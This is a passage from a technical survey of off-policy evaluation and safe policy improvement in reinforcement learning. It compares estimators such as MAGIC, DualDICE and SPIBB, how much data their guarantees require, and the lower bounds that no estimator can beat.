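*Marginalized importance sampling* estimates the state ratios and uses them as weights. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, designed their version for problems with few states but so many actions that most of them rarely appear in the data. Instead of counting transitions for every action, they estimate how the evaluation policy moves between states by reweighting one step at a time:

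$$\hat P_t^e(s'\mid s)=\frac{1}{n_t(s)}\sum_{i:\,s_t^i=s}\frac{\pi_e(a_t^i\mid s)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\mid s)}\,\mathbf 1(s_{t+1}^i=s'),$$

where $n_t(s)$ is the number of trajectories in state s at step t. They estimate the average reward in each state the same way, then calculate forward as with a learned model. The method needs the behavior policy's action probabilities, but it also works with continuous actions.

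On a simulated problem with two states, continuous actions and 64 steps, the method's error fell in proportion to 1/√n from the smallest sample sizes onward, where n is the number of trajectories. Ordinary importance sampling had not reached that rate after 4,096 trajectories.

Liu and colleagues wanted a method for processes that run indefinitely, where a whole-trajectory weight may not even exist. They estimate a single ratio w(s) between the long-run shares of time that the two policies spend in each state. The correct ratio satisfies a balance condition for every state s′:

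$$E\big[w(s)\,\rho(a\mid s)-w(s')\,\big|\,s'\big]=0,$$

where the average is over recorded transitions that end in s′, and ρ(a | s) is the ratio of the action probabilities. In other words, the weight flowing into a state must equal the weight of the state itself. When there are many states, the data rarely contain two transitions into exactly the same one, so nobody can check this condition state by state. The method instead multiplies the imbalance by a test function f(s′) and averages over all transitions. It looks for the w that keeps this average close to zero even for the worst test function in a chosen set.

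This identifies the correct ratio only if the evaluation policy has a unique long-run distribution, the behavior policy visits every state, and the set of test functions is rich enough. Including the evaluation policy's true value function in the set is enough to limit the error in the estimated reward.

DualDICE (Nachum et al., 2019) learns such ratios without knowing the behavior policy. It gave its name to the DICE family of methods, which estimate corrections to the distribution of states and actions. Duan and Wang observe that a version of DualDICE with linear functions produces the same estimate as fitted Q-evaluation. The two methods are therefore more similar than their derivations suggest, and which works better depends mainly on what each has to approximate.

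Long-run ratios can fail when episodes end. In the 64-step problem, agents never leave one of the two states once they reach it, so the long-run distribution puts all its weight on that state. Xie and colleagues found that an estimator based on Liu and colleagues' approach did not improve with more data, because that distribution poorly describes 64 steps.

### Combining predictions with weights

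Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weights in the doubly robust estimator from the previous section with $\bar w_t^i$, trajectory i's weight at step t divided by the sum of all the trajectories' weights at that step:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V(s_1^i)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\bar w_t^i\Big(r_t^i+\hat V(s_{t+1}^i)-\hat Q(s_t^i,a_t^i)\Big).$$

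The first term is the model's estimate, and the second corrects it using the observed data. If rewards or transitions are random, the bracket is not zero even when the model is perfect, so large trajectory weights add noise to an estimate that was already correct. A model alone can therefore beat both doubly robust versions, and it did beat the original version in some of Jiang and Li's tests.

Thomas and Brunskill's solution is a blended estimator called MAGIC. For each of several cutoffs j, it uses importance weights for the rewards up to step j and the model for the rest. A small j gives low variance but more bias from the model, and a large j does the opposite. MAGIC then takes a weighted average of these estimates, with the mixing weights x chosen to minimize the estimated squared error

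$$x^\top\big(\hat\Omega+\hat b\,\hat b^\top\big)x ,$$

where $\hat\Omega$ contains the estimated variances and covariances, and $\hat b$ the estimated biases. It estimates each bias as the distance from a confidence interval around the fully weighted estimate. With little data, that interval is wide and the model appears unbiased, so the blend tends to rely on the model even when the model is wrong.

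They tested these estimators on Thomas's gridworld and on simple problems built to show where each kind of method succeeds or fails, with 128 trials per setting:

- **Gridworld:** the weighted doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error more than ten times lower than the other estimators that use importance weights.
- **A model that cannot represent the problem:** the model's error stopped falling as the data grew, while the weighted doubly robust estimator kept improving.
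- **A model that quickly becomes accurate:** the model alone did best, and MAGIC came close to it.
- **A hidden state early in the trajectory only:** MAGIC did better than all the other estimators, because it could use weights for the early steps and the model for the later ones.

MAGIC's error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier estimators, but the tests used small simulated problems, some of them designed for the comparison. MAGIC also produces an estimate without a guaranteed bound.

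Thomas and Brunskill still use trajectory weights. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, instead combine estimated Q-functions with estimated state-action ratios. They fit both on one part of the data and apply them to another, then swap the parts. The final error depends on the product of the errors in the two components. If each error shrinks at about n<sup>−1/4</sup>, their product shrinks at about n<sup>−1/2</sup>, and the estimator reaches the smallest variance possible for large samples. It converges to the right answer even if only one component does.

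### How the error grows with the horizon

The table gives the leading term of the squared error in each paper, without constants and converted to returns between 0 and 1. Here n is the number of trajectories, τ<sub>s</sub> is the largest state ratio at any step, and τ<sub>a</sub> is the largest action ratio.

| Result | Problem | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | finite states, any number of actions | Lτ<sub>s</sub>τ<sub>a</sub>/n |
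| Yin and Wang (2020) | finite states and actions | τ<sub>s</sub>τ<sub>a</sub>/n |
| Duan and Wang | value functions linear in known features | L(1 + χ²)/n |

Xie and colleagues assume that trajectories are independent, that the state contains everything relevant, and that rewards have bounded means and variances. At each step, the behavior policy must have some chance of reaching every state that the evaluation policy can reach at that step, and both ratios must be finite. In the one-state problem with 100 steps, their simplified bound on the squared error is 720/n, compared with about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>/n for whole-trajectory weights.

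Yin and Wang's *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* removes the remaining factor of L by counting transitions separately for each action. Their estimator is essentially the learned model described above. They make similar assumptions, with bounds on the rewards themselves and a finite number of actions. For large samples, the estimator reaches the limit that Jiang and Li derived for problems where different histories can lead to the same state. It even does better than averaging the returns of trajectories from the evaluation policy itself, because that average does not pool records from the same state.

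However, the theorem applies only once the data contain enough records of every state-action pair at every step. If the rarest pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000, this takes at least 195,000 trajectories. A separate result bounds the error with high probability instead of on average. It requires a behavior policy that visits all state-action pairs about equally often, and a hospital's doctors would not treat patients that way.

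The bound by Duan and Wang replaces the largest ratios with a divergence between the states and actions that the evaluation policy visits and those in the data. In a finite problem without further structure, this is the ordinary chi-square divergence. With linear functions, only differences that the features can detect count:

$$1+\chi^2=\sup_f\frac{\big(E_{e}[f]\big)^2}{E_{b}[f^2]} ,$$

where f ranges over all weighted sums of the features, $E_e$ averages over the evaluation policy's visits, with earlier steps counting more, and $E_b$ averages over the data.

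For example, suppose half of the patients in a one-decision problem received a dose of 0 and half a dose of 1, and the evaluation policy always gives a dose of 2. The ordinary divergence is infinite because nobody received that dose. But if the outcome is a straight-line function of the dose, 1 + χ² is only 10. This relies on the line continuing to a dose of 2, which cannot be checked with data from doses 0 and 1.

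Their main condition is *completeness*. Weighted sums of the features must be able to represent both the reward and the expected value of any such sum at the next step, when the evaluation policy chooses the next action. Adding features does not necessarily help, because the condition must then hold for the new features too. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) proposes a way to estimate visitation ratios without this condition.

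Duan and Wang also assume independent trajectories, data that vary in all the features, and a minimum number of transitions that grows with dL³. With 10 features, 100 steps and the most favorable constants, their theorem requires more than 200 million trajectories at 95% confidence. So these results establish how the error grows, but they don't help much in deciding how many records a hospital needs.

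### When the recorded state is incomplete

Suppose a drug helps only patients who receive it at exactly one of two visits, so the return is 1 for one dose and 0 for none or two. The old policy gave the drug by coin flip at each visit. The record of the second visit does not include what happened at the first.

The evaluation policy gives the drug at both visits, and its true return is 0. Half of the patients who received the drug at the second visit had not received it at the first, so the average return of those treated at the second visit is 0.5. A learned model, fitted Q-evaluation and marginalized importance sampling all converge to 0.5 because each assumes that the first treatment no longer matters, while the estimate from whole-trajectory weights converges to 0.

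When the recorded state is incomplete, more data makes the wrong answer look more certain. Thomas's original methods avoid this error because they do not need a complete state. The two approaches can be combined when the state is recorded completely only some of the time. In a test where the agent could recognize its state at every other step, Xie and colleagues pooled data at the recognizable states and multiplied the ratios for the steps between them.

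### The robotics objection

A company can record data from 100,000 users, but a robot may produce only a few dozen trajectories before it wears out or breaks. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, object that the exact trajectory-weighted bounds need too much data for fields such as robotics, and propose combining the bootstrap with learned models instead. For each resampled data set, they learn a new model, simulate the evaluation policy in it, and use the average simulated return in place of the importance-weighted estimate.

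They also tried the same procedure with the weighted doubly robust estimator, using one model for all the resampled data sets. In mountain car, with up to 100 decisions and random data, both methods gave tighter bounds with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling. Over 400 trials, their error rates were well below 5%, except with only two trajectories. The models assumed that an untried action would leave the car where it was. This assumption is pessimistic in mountain car, so it made the bounds safer than a more optimistic one would have.

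Hanna and colleagues' second test used a simulated agent that moves between cliffs, with continuous positions and speeds. When the model could represent the true motion, its bounds quickly became tight. When they deliberately gave the model the wrong features, the bound converged to too low a value. They point out that the bias could just as well have been upward, which would make the bound unsafe. Bootstrapping does not reveal this bias, just as it does not reveal the bias of weighted importance sampling.

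They derive a limit on the bias, but it is too loose to subtract from the bound. For a return between 0 and 1, it is

$$2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{E\left[w\,\ln\frac{p_e(h)}{\hat p_e(h)}\right]} ,$$

where w is the trajectory's importance weight and $p_e$ and $\hat p_e$ are its probabilities under the evaluation policy in reality and in the model. Guaranteeing a bias of at most 0.1 would require an expected value of at most 0.00125 for the whole trajectory. The formula also contains the trajectory weight that the model was supposed to avoid.

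The objection to exact bounds is fair, but Hanna and colleagues tested no robots, and they note that robot motion can be complex and hard to model. They recommend bootstrapped importance sampling when models predict poorly, and exact bounds when safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data.

### Exact and approximate intervals

Later bootstrap methods have similar limits. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) proves that bootstrap intervals for model-style estimates are valid given enough data and coverage, but says these conditions often fail in practice. Its remedies can make the intervals too wide or biased. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) applies the bootstrap to fitted Q-evaluation.

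*CoinDICE* (2020) constructs intervals without knowing the behavior policy. It represents the Q-function with features and considers many ways of reweighting the recorded transitions that stay close to equal weights. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value these reweightings produce. Its error rate approaches the chosen level as the data grow, so the interval is approximate for a given data set. The paper also derives a finite-sample bound and reports that the method did better than several strong alternatives on various benchmarks.

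Duan and Wang give an exact interval computable from the data. It requires completeness, rewards within known limits and transitions recorded in time order. The trajectories need not be independent, and the behavior policy can be unknown and can change during data collection.

The drawback of the exact interval is its large margin. In the one-state problem with 20 steps, a rough calculation from its formula gives a margin of more than 1 with 100,000 trajectories at 95% confidence, which is too wide to narrow down a return between 0 and 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 30 million trajectories. A t-test with per-decision weights would need only about 130,000, although its error rate is approximate. With 100 steps, the exact interval needs about 200 million trajectories, while the t-test needs almost 10<sup>21</sup>.

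## Can improvement be made safe by changing the policy only where data are plentiful?

A learned model is least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the data, so one precaution is to keep the old policy wherever there are few records. In simulations this often works well, even when the threshold for changing the policy is only ten or twenty records of an action. But the proofs of safety require millions of records of each action in each state, so they provide no useful guarantee for the versions that researchers run.

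The search-and-test algorithm from 2015 accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. The methods in this section can change the policy in some states and leave it alone in others, so having little data on one state doesn't block improvements elsewhere.

### Counting the records

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe a method known as SPIBB, for problems with a finite number of states and actions:

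1. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
2. Learn a model from the observed frequencies, as in the previous section.
3. Find the policy with the highest return in that model, with one restriction. If a state-action pair has fewer records than a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one.

The table adapts an example from their paper. It shows a single state that occurs 40 times in the data, with a threshold of 10.

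| Action | Records | Estimated return | Old policy | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action D looks best, but its estimate rests on only eight records and might be luck, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.2. Action A also has too few records, so its probability stays at 0.1 even though it looks worst. B and C have enough records, so SPIBB gives their combined probability to the better of the two. This raises the estimated return from this state from 0.52 to 0.60, compared with an estimated 0.80 for always choosing D. If only one action had reached the threshold, SPIBB could not have changed the policy in this state.

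The relaxed variant can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. It reaches 0.64 here and did better than SPIBB in most of the experiments, but it has no proof of safety.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

SPIBB simplifies an earlier idea. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider every model M that is reasonably consistent with the data, and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement across all of them:

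$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M}\ \big(V_M(\pi)-V_M(\pi_b)\big).$$

A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst possible return is at least as high as the old policy's best possible return. Petrik and colleagues show how this test can reject an obvious improvement. In their example, the old policy makes a mistake in a well-understood state that lowers its return by 1. It then acts optimally in a second state, where the outcome could be −10 or +10 depending on which model is correct. Correcting the mistake gives a return of −9 or 11, compared with −10 or 10 for the old policy. The test rejects the correction because −9 is less than 10, even though the correction raises the return by 1 in either model.

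The best policy sometimes has to be random. Suppose one action gains 1 in the first of two possible models and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by coin flip guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the actions the old policy takes. In tests on a simulated website and a battery that buys and sells energy, it improved on the old policy more than the other methods did in most cases, especially with few samples. But Laroche and colleagues object that if the old policy takes every action some of the time, the approximation treats the whole model as exact and gives no protection. SPIBB instead optimizes in a single estimated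 model and limits the set of policies. It can miss the best policy by Petrik and colleagues' criterion, but it takes little computation.

### How many records the guarantee needs

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy falls at most ζ below the old one, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big(\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_b)\big).$$

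Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $\hat V$ is a policy's return in the learned model. The last bracket is the estimated gain. Nobody knows it in advance, so a cautious plan sets it to zero and solves for the threshold:

$$N=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

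Their main test problem is a five-by-five grid with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. For an allowed loss of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the logarithm is 25.6 and the threshold is about 32.8 million records per state-action pair. The policy can change in a state only after at least two actions there reach the threshold, which would take more than 65 million visits to that state.

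Their experiments on finite problems typically used thresholds of 10 or 20. The next table shows the loss the theorem allows on the grid at different thresholds, before subtracting the estimated gain.

| Records per pair | Allowed loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 181 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 328,000 | 1 (the largest loss possible) |
| 2 million | 0.4 (the old policy's entire return) |
| 32.8 million | 0.1 |

Counting the estimated gain reduces the data needed, but the requirement is still millions of records per pair. The old policy's return on the grid is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. If the estimated gain is the full 0.2, it takes about 3.6 million records per pair to limit the loss to 0.1, and about 8.2 million to prove that the new policy is no worse.

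The requirement is so high because the proof assumes that the model's errors are all harmful and accumulate over about 20 steps. Keeping the total loss below 0.1 then requires the errors in each pair's predicted next-state probabilities to add up to at most 0.00125. The proof also has to cover every possible set of next states, which is why the bound contains $2^{|S|}$. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a factor of 2 in one step of the proof is unnecessary. Removing it would reduce the requirement to 8.2 million.

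The formula solves the problem of long trajectories in the sense that the threshold grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), rather than exponentially as with trajectory weights. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, doubling that number takes four times as many records per pair. But SPIBB doesn't make very different policies easier to evaluate. It rules them out if they depend on actions that the old policy rarely took.

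The proof also requires that the old policy generated the data. It groups each well-recorded action with the old policy's poorly recorded actions that follow it, and treats the group as a single option of the kind Guo and colleagues used. The data then show where these options lead, even though each rare action inside them has few records.

### What happens with thresholds of 10 or 20

Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment on finite problems 100,000 times, with a new data set each time, and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. On the grid, moves go in the intended direction 75% of the time. SPIBB's worst runs did at least as well as the old policy, except when the threshold was low and the data set had only ten trajectories, where they did slightly worse.

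Optimizing in the learned model without restriction improved average performance but fairly often produced terrible policies, sometimes even with large data sets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that even a large data set contained them only once or twice, and a lucky outcome could make them look excellent. The search-and-test algorithm performed best when allowed an error probability of 0.9, a nominal confidence of only 10%. In that setting it was nearly safe but stayed well short of the best policy.

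They also generated random problems with 50 states. When the old policy was already close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe by the paper's standard. When the old policy was poor, unrestricted optimization was also safe, and it did better than SPIBB with small data sets. With 50 states and a threshold of 10, the theorem allows a loss of 236, which is consistent with any result. The paper therefore overstates its case when it says that the theory predicts the losses that remained in the hardest cases.

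These experiments are good evidence that low thresholds prevent many bad updates, but they can't show that a threshold of 10 is safe on a new problem. Suppose an action causes a disaster in one use out of 20. Ten records of that action have a 60% chance of containing no disaster, and twenty have a 36% chance. The action would then look harmless in the estimated model, and SPIBB could adopt it. With 150 records, the chance of missing the disaster falls below 1 in 2,000, which is low enough to give 95% confidence of not missing it in any of 100 such state-action pairs. If the disaster happened once in 1,000 uses, the same confidence would take about 7,600 records per pair. Ten or twenty records can therefore be far too few, but ruling out this particular mistake doesn't take millions.

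Researchers using a simulator can also try several thresholds and see which are safe, because they know each policy's true return. A hospital would have to choose a threshold without that information.

### Reducing the proved requirement

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, tighten the proof by breaking each transition into a series of two-way splits. Instead of estimating at once which of many states comes next, they first consider whether it is the first state on a list, then, if not, whether it is the second, and so on. This leaves every policy's return unchanged and happens only in the proof, so neither the data nor the algorithm has to change. The threshold becomes

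$$N=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta},$$

which grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. A second version replaces the general bound on the error of each split with a tighter one based on the beta distribution, starting from a uniform prior over the unknown probability. The table gives the records needed per pair with 4 actions and the same settings as before.

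| States | Original SPIBB | Two-way splits | Two-way splits with beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 million | 18.3 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 21.8 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 27.7 million | 22 million |

The first change reduces the data requirement by a factor of 1.8 with 25 states and 33 with 1,000. Wienhöft and colleagues claim a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but their formulas give less than 5. They acknowledge that the remaining requirement is infeasible in practice.

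The researchers therefore set SPIBB's threshold by hand, calculated the loss it allows, and ran the algorithm again with the lower thresholds that allow the same loss under the new bounds. On the 25-state grid, this lowered the threshold from 20 to about 11. The beta version needed about half as much data as the original SPIBB to begin improving on the old policy. But the allowed loss in such a comparison is far larger than any loss that could occur, so the result mainly shows that a lower threshold also worked on these problems.

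### A proof of safety that failed

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since an action with nine records is frozen and one with eleven is free. *Soft-SPIBB*, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), lets every probability change but limits the total change in each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon .$$

The uncertainty e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so well-recorded actions can change more.

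Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that the published proof of this method's safety doesn't work. The proof assumes that the average uncertainty at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.95, that limit is about 1.05 times. But if a state with 100 records leads equally often to four others, each of those has about 25 records, so its uncertainty is twice as high. With only two successors, the uncertainty is still about 1.41 times as high, which breaks the assumption. On the randomly generated problems they tested, the assumption never held for all pairs when the discount factor was above 0.6.

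Their corrected version also requires that, in every state, the new policy favor actions that led to returns at least as high, on average, as the old policy's choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The theorem assumes independent returns, but returns from repeated visits to a state within one long trajectory generally aren't independent.

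Scholl and colleagues tested how much data it takes to get both a meaningful bound and a better policy. In their test problem, which has 25 states and 5 actions, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over the edge. The old policy scores 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1. They allowed a loss of 8 from the old policy's score, so the guarantee only had to rule out scores below 21.5.

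Even with this generous allowance, Scholl and colleagues left the original SPIBB out of the test because it would have needed far more than ten million observations to change the policy. Their paper gives the required threshold as 1,832,114 records per pair at δ = 0.05, but its settings give about 2.07 million; the printed number matches δ = 0.95. The threshold is lower than the 32.8 million on the grid because the allowed loss is 40% of $V_{\max}$ instead of 10%.

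The table shows the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs for the methods tested. DUIPI is an older method that lowers each action's estimated value according to its estimated variance.

| Recorded steps | Corrected Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Corrected Soft-SPIBB, empirical Bernstein | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
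| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With a million steps, the corrected Soft-SPIBB achieved less than half of the possible improvement in its worst runs, and its guaranteed lower bound was still 21.5. DUIPI did better and had a far more useful bound, but that bound is approximate because it assumes normally distributed action values and ignores correlations between the estimates. All the bounds held in every run, which suggests that they could be tighter.

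In a separate comparison, Scholl and colleagues tuned each method for performance alone. The best thresholds for SPIBB were 7 and 10. The best setting for the Soft-SPIBB methods was δ = 1, which provides no guarantee because its lower bound on the probability of success is zero.

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB pose another difficulty for hospitals because both need the old policy's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates these probabilities from the data and claims safety bounds for both methods in finite problems. According to Scholl and colleagues, the paper repeats the mistaken claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe.

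### Larger problems

Most real problems have too many states to count. Laroche and colleagues tried a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. They replaced exact counts with the number of nearby records with the same action, giving closer records more weight. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, ordinary training produced policies worse on average than the old one. Any threshold of at least 1 improved the average, and thresholds of 8 or more also improved the worst 10% of 300 runs. The theorem does not cover this version, because it applies only to exact counts in finite problems.

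Known structure can also reduce the amount of data needed. In Petrik and colleagues' battery problem, the physics of charging is known and only the price is uncertain. The price doesn't depend on what the battery does, so every recorded step provides information about it. One therefore has to estimate only the transitions between 10 price levels, rather than the outcomes of 1,000 state-action pairs. By a rough calculation from SPIBB's formula, this reduces the total data requirement by a factor of about 600 without weakening the guarantee. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also aims to reduce the data requirement in this way. Wienhöft and colleagues mention a version of SPIBB that handles large state spaces with tree search, which makes the policy easier to compute but doesn't add data.

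Recent work still relies on thresholds set by hand. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the amount of data needed per state-action pair "substantial" and describes SPIBB as a practical alternative. SPIBB is practical because the user can choose a low threshold, but a low threshold also makes the guarantee meaningless.

### Hidden information and several agents

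When the recorded state is incomplete, high counts don't make a change safe. In the previous section's example, a drug works only if the patient receives it at exactly one of two visits, and the record of the second visit omits the first treatment. The old policy flips a coin at each visit and has a return of 0.5. In the learned model, both actions look equally good at both visits, apart from chance variation in the data. SPIBB may therefore choose either action at each visit, and it has about an even chance of choosing the same one twice, which reduces the return to 0 however many patients are in the data.

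Including the first treatment in the state restores the guarantee. Simão and colleagues (2023) similarly used policies with limited memory to extend safe improvement to partially observed problems. But memory multiplies the number of states. With 25 possible observations and 4 actions, remembering the previous observation and action gives 2,500 states and 10,000 state-action pairs, instead of 25 states and 100 pairs. Wienhöft and colleagues' first formula raises the threshold only from 18 million to 30 million records, but a hundred times as many pairs have to reach it.

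Several agents acting together cause a similar problem. If they all observe the full state and choose their actions jointly, SPIBB's theorem applies unchanged. But five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so even 25 states give 25,600 state-action pairs. The threshold rises to about 32 million, and most joint actions will rarely occur in the data.

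## When can no estimator succeed with a feasible amount of data?

A better method can fix some of the failures described so far, but none can help when two environments would produce almost the same data even though the new policy performs very differently in them. This can happen because the data rarely contain the trajectories that matter, there are too many states to see any of them twice, or an unrecorded factor influenced the data.

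### The combination lock

In a *combination lock* problem, such as the one by Guo and colleagues described earlier, one wrong choice ends any chance of a reward. With 20 steps and two actions per step, a policy that picks actions uniformly at random earns the reward in about one in a million trajectories, while an evaluation policy that chooses correctly 90% of the time earns it in about 12% of trajectories.

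Suppose two environments differ only in the reward for opening the lock, which is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The evaluation policy's expected return is 0.12 in the first and 0 in the second, but the data look the same unless a recorded trajectory opens the lock. With 100,000 trajectories, there is a 91% chance that none does. Any estimate is then wrong by at least 0.06 in one of the two environments, so in at least one of them, the estimator has an error that large at least 45% of the time.

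Unlike Jiang and Li's variance limit, this argument applies to every estimator, including learned models and weighted importance sampling. Exact lower bounds remain valid but will usually be zero, and a safe improvement algorithm will usually return no solution.

The table shows how many trajectories it takes to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. The last column is for an agent that can see when it has made a wrong choice and adjust its next attempt, so it needs at most one failure per step to learn the combination.

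| Steps | Success rate of the 90% policy | Coin-flip data | Data where each correct action has probability 0.1 | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3,100 | 30 billion | at most 11 |
| 20 | 12% | 3.1 million | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | at most 21 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 3.3 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>40</sup> | at most 41 |

Collecting data in a few large rounds also helps. If wrong choices are visible, 100,000 trajectories with actions chosen by coin flip have a 95% chance of revealing the first 15 correct actions. A second policy that repeats those actions and chooses the last five by coin flip opens the lock once in 32 attempts on average. But someone has to approve the second policy before any data show that it earns more than the first.

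Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turn the lock into a general lower bound. They consider problems with S states, A actions and H decisions, where someone has to fix the behavior policy before knowing anything about the environment. Finding a policy within ε of the best one, with probability 1 − δ, can then take on the order of

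$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, even with the best choice of behavior policy. In their proof, the correct action in each state is the one that the behavior policy takes least often. Choosing all actions equally often is therefore the best protection against the worst case.

They also prove that finding a policy within ε of the best can take exponentially many trajectories, even when the behavior policy is known to be within 2ε of the best. This matters for safe policy improvement, where the old policy is usually a reasonable one. The theorem is about finding a policy, but the comparison of two environments above gives the same kind of limit for evaluating one.

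The exponent stops growing with the horizon H once H exceeds the number of states S. When transitions are deterministic, this is because an agent can reach any reachable state in at most S − 1 steps. With 10 states and two actions, a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random follows a shortest route to any given reachable state in at least 1 of every 512 trajectories on average, however long the trajectories are.

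Xiao and colleagues give a nearly matching upper bound for random transitions too, but one claim in its proof appears to be wrong. They claim that, at any step, no policy is more than $A^S$ times as likely as a uniformly random one to be in a given state and take a given action. Suppose there are two states and two actions, so the claimed limit is 4, and one action keeps the agent where it is while the other leads to a dead end. After ten steps, a policy that always stays is 2,048 times as likely as the random policy to still be in the starting state and stay once more. The lower bound does not depend on this claim.

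### Too many states to count

When most states appear only once in the data, an analyst has to generalize from similar states, usually by choosing a value function from a family of candidates. *Realizability* means that the family contains the true value function. In ordinary regression, a moderate sample is enough for an accurate fit if realizability holds and the data vary in all the features. The polynomial bounds for fitted Q-evaluation also require completeness, a much stronger condition introduced earlier, and for years nobody knew whether a better algorithm could work without it.

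Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that evaluating a policy can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the number of steps. This holds even if the data cover the features well and the value function of every policy is a weighted sum of the features (realizability).

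Their proof is short enough to give in full. Take eight features and 20 steps. Each step has four ordinary states and one special state:

- In an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next step's special state, and action 2 leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number.
- The special state always leads to the next special state.
- Ordinary states pay nothing before the last step. There they pay +1 or −1 at random, with a tiny average r.

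The first four features identify the ordinary states under action 1, and the other four identify them under action 2. The special state's first four features are each 1/2, and the rest are 0. Under any linear value function, the special state's value is therefore half the sum of the four ordinary states' values under action 1. Since those four values are equal, the special state's value is twice each of them.

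The rewards in the special states make this true. At the last step, an ordinary state is worth r and the special state 2r. One step earlier, action 1 in an ordinary state leads to the special state and is worth 2r, so the special state at that step must be worth 4r. The values double with each earlier step, so the special state at the first step, where every trajectory starts, is worth $2^{20}r$.

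Now compare r = 0 with $r=2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The evaluation policy's expected return is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The data contain all ordinary states and both actions equally often at every step, which is the best possible coverage of the eight features, but they never contain a special state. The recorded transitions are the same in both environments, and so are the rewards before the last step, which are all zero. The only difference is whether the last rewards average zero or one millionth. Telling these apart with 90% reliability takes about $6.6/r^2$ records of the last step, or 7 trillion. ∎

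The polynomial bounds for finite problems don't contradict this, because they require data from the states that the evaluation policy visits. There are only 100 states here, and a single record of the first special state would be enough to answer the question. Completeness also fails. If the estimated value of the next special state is wrong by x, the linear function makes the estimate for the current one wrong by 2x. This is the problem of extrapolating to an untried dose, repeated 20 times. Wang and colleagues note that polynomial bounds are possible again if completeness holds, or if the data are close enough to what the evaluation policy would produce that the total growth in error is small.

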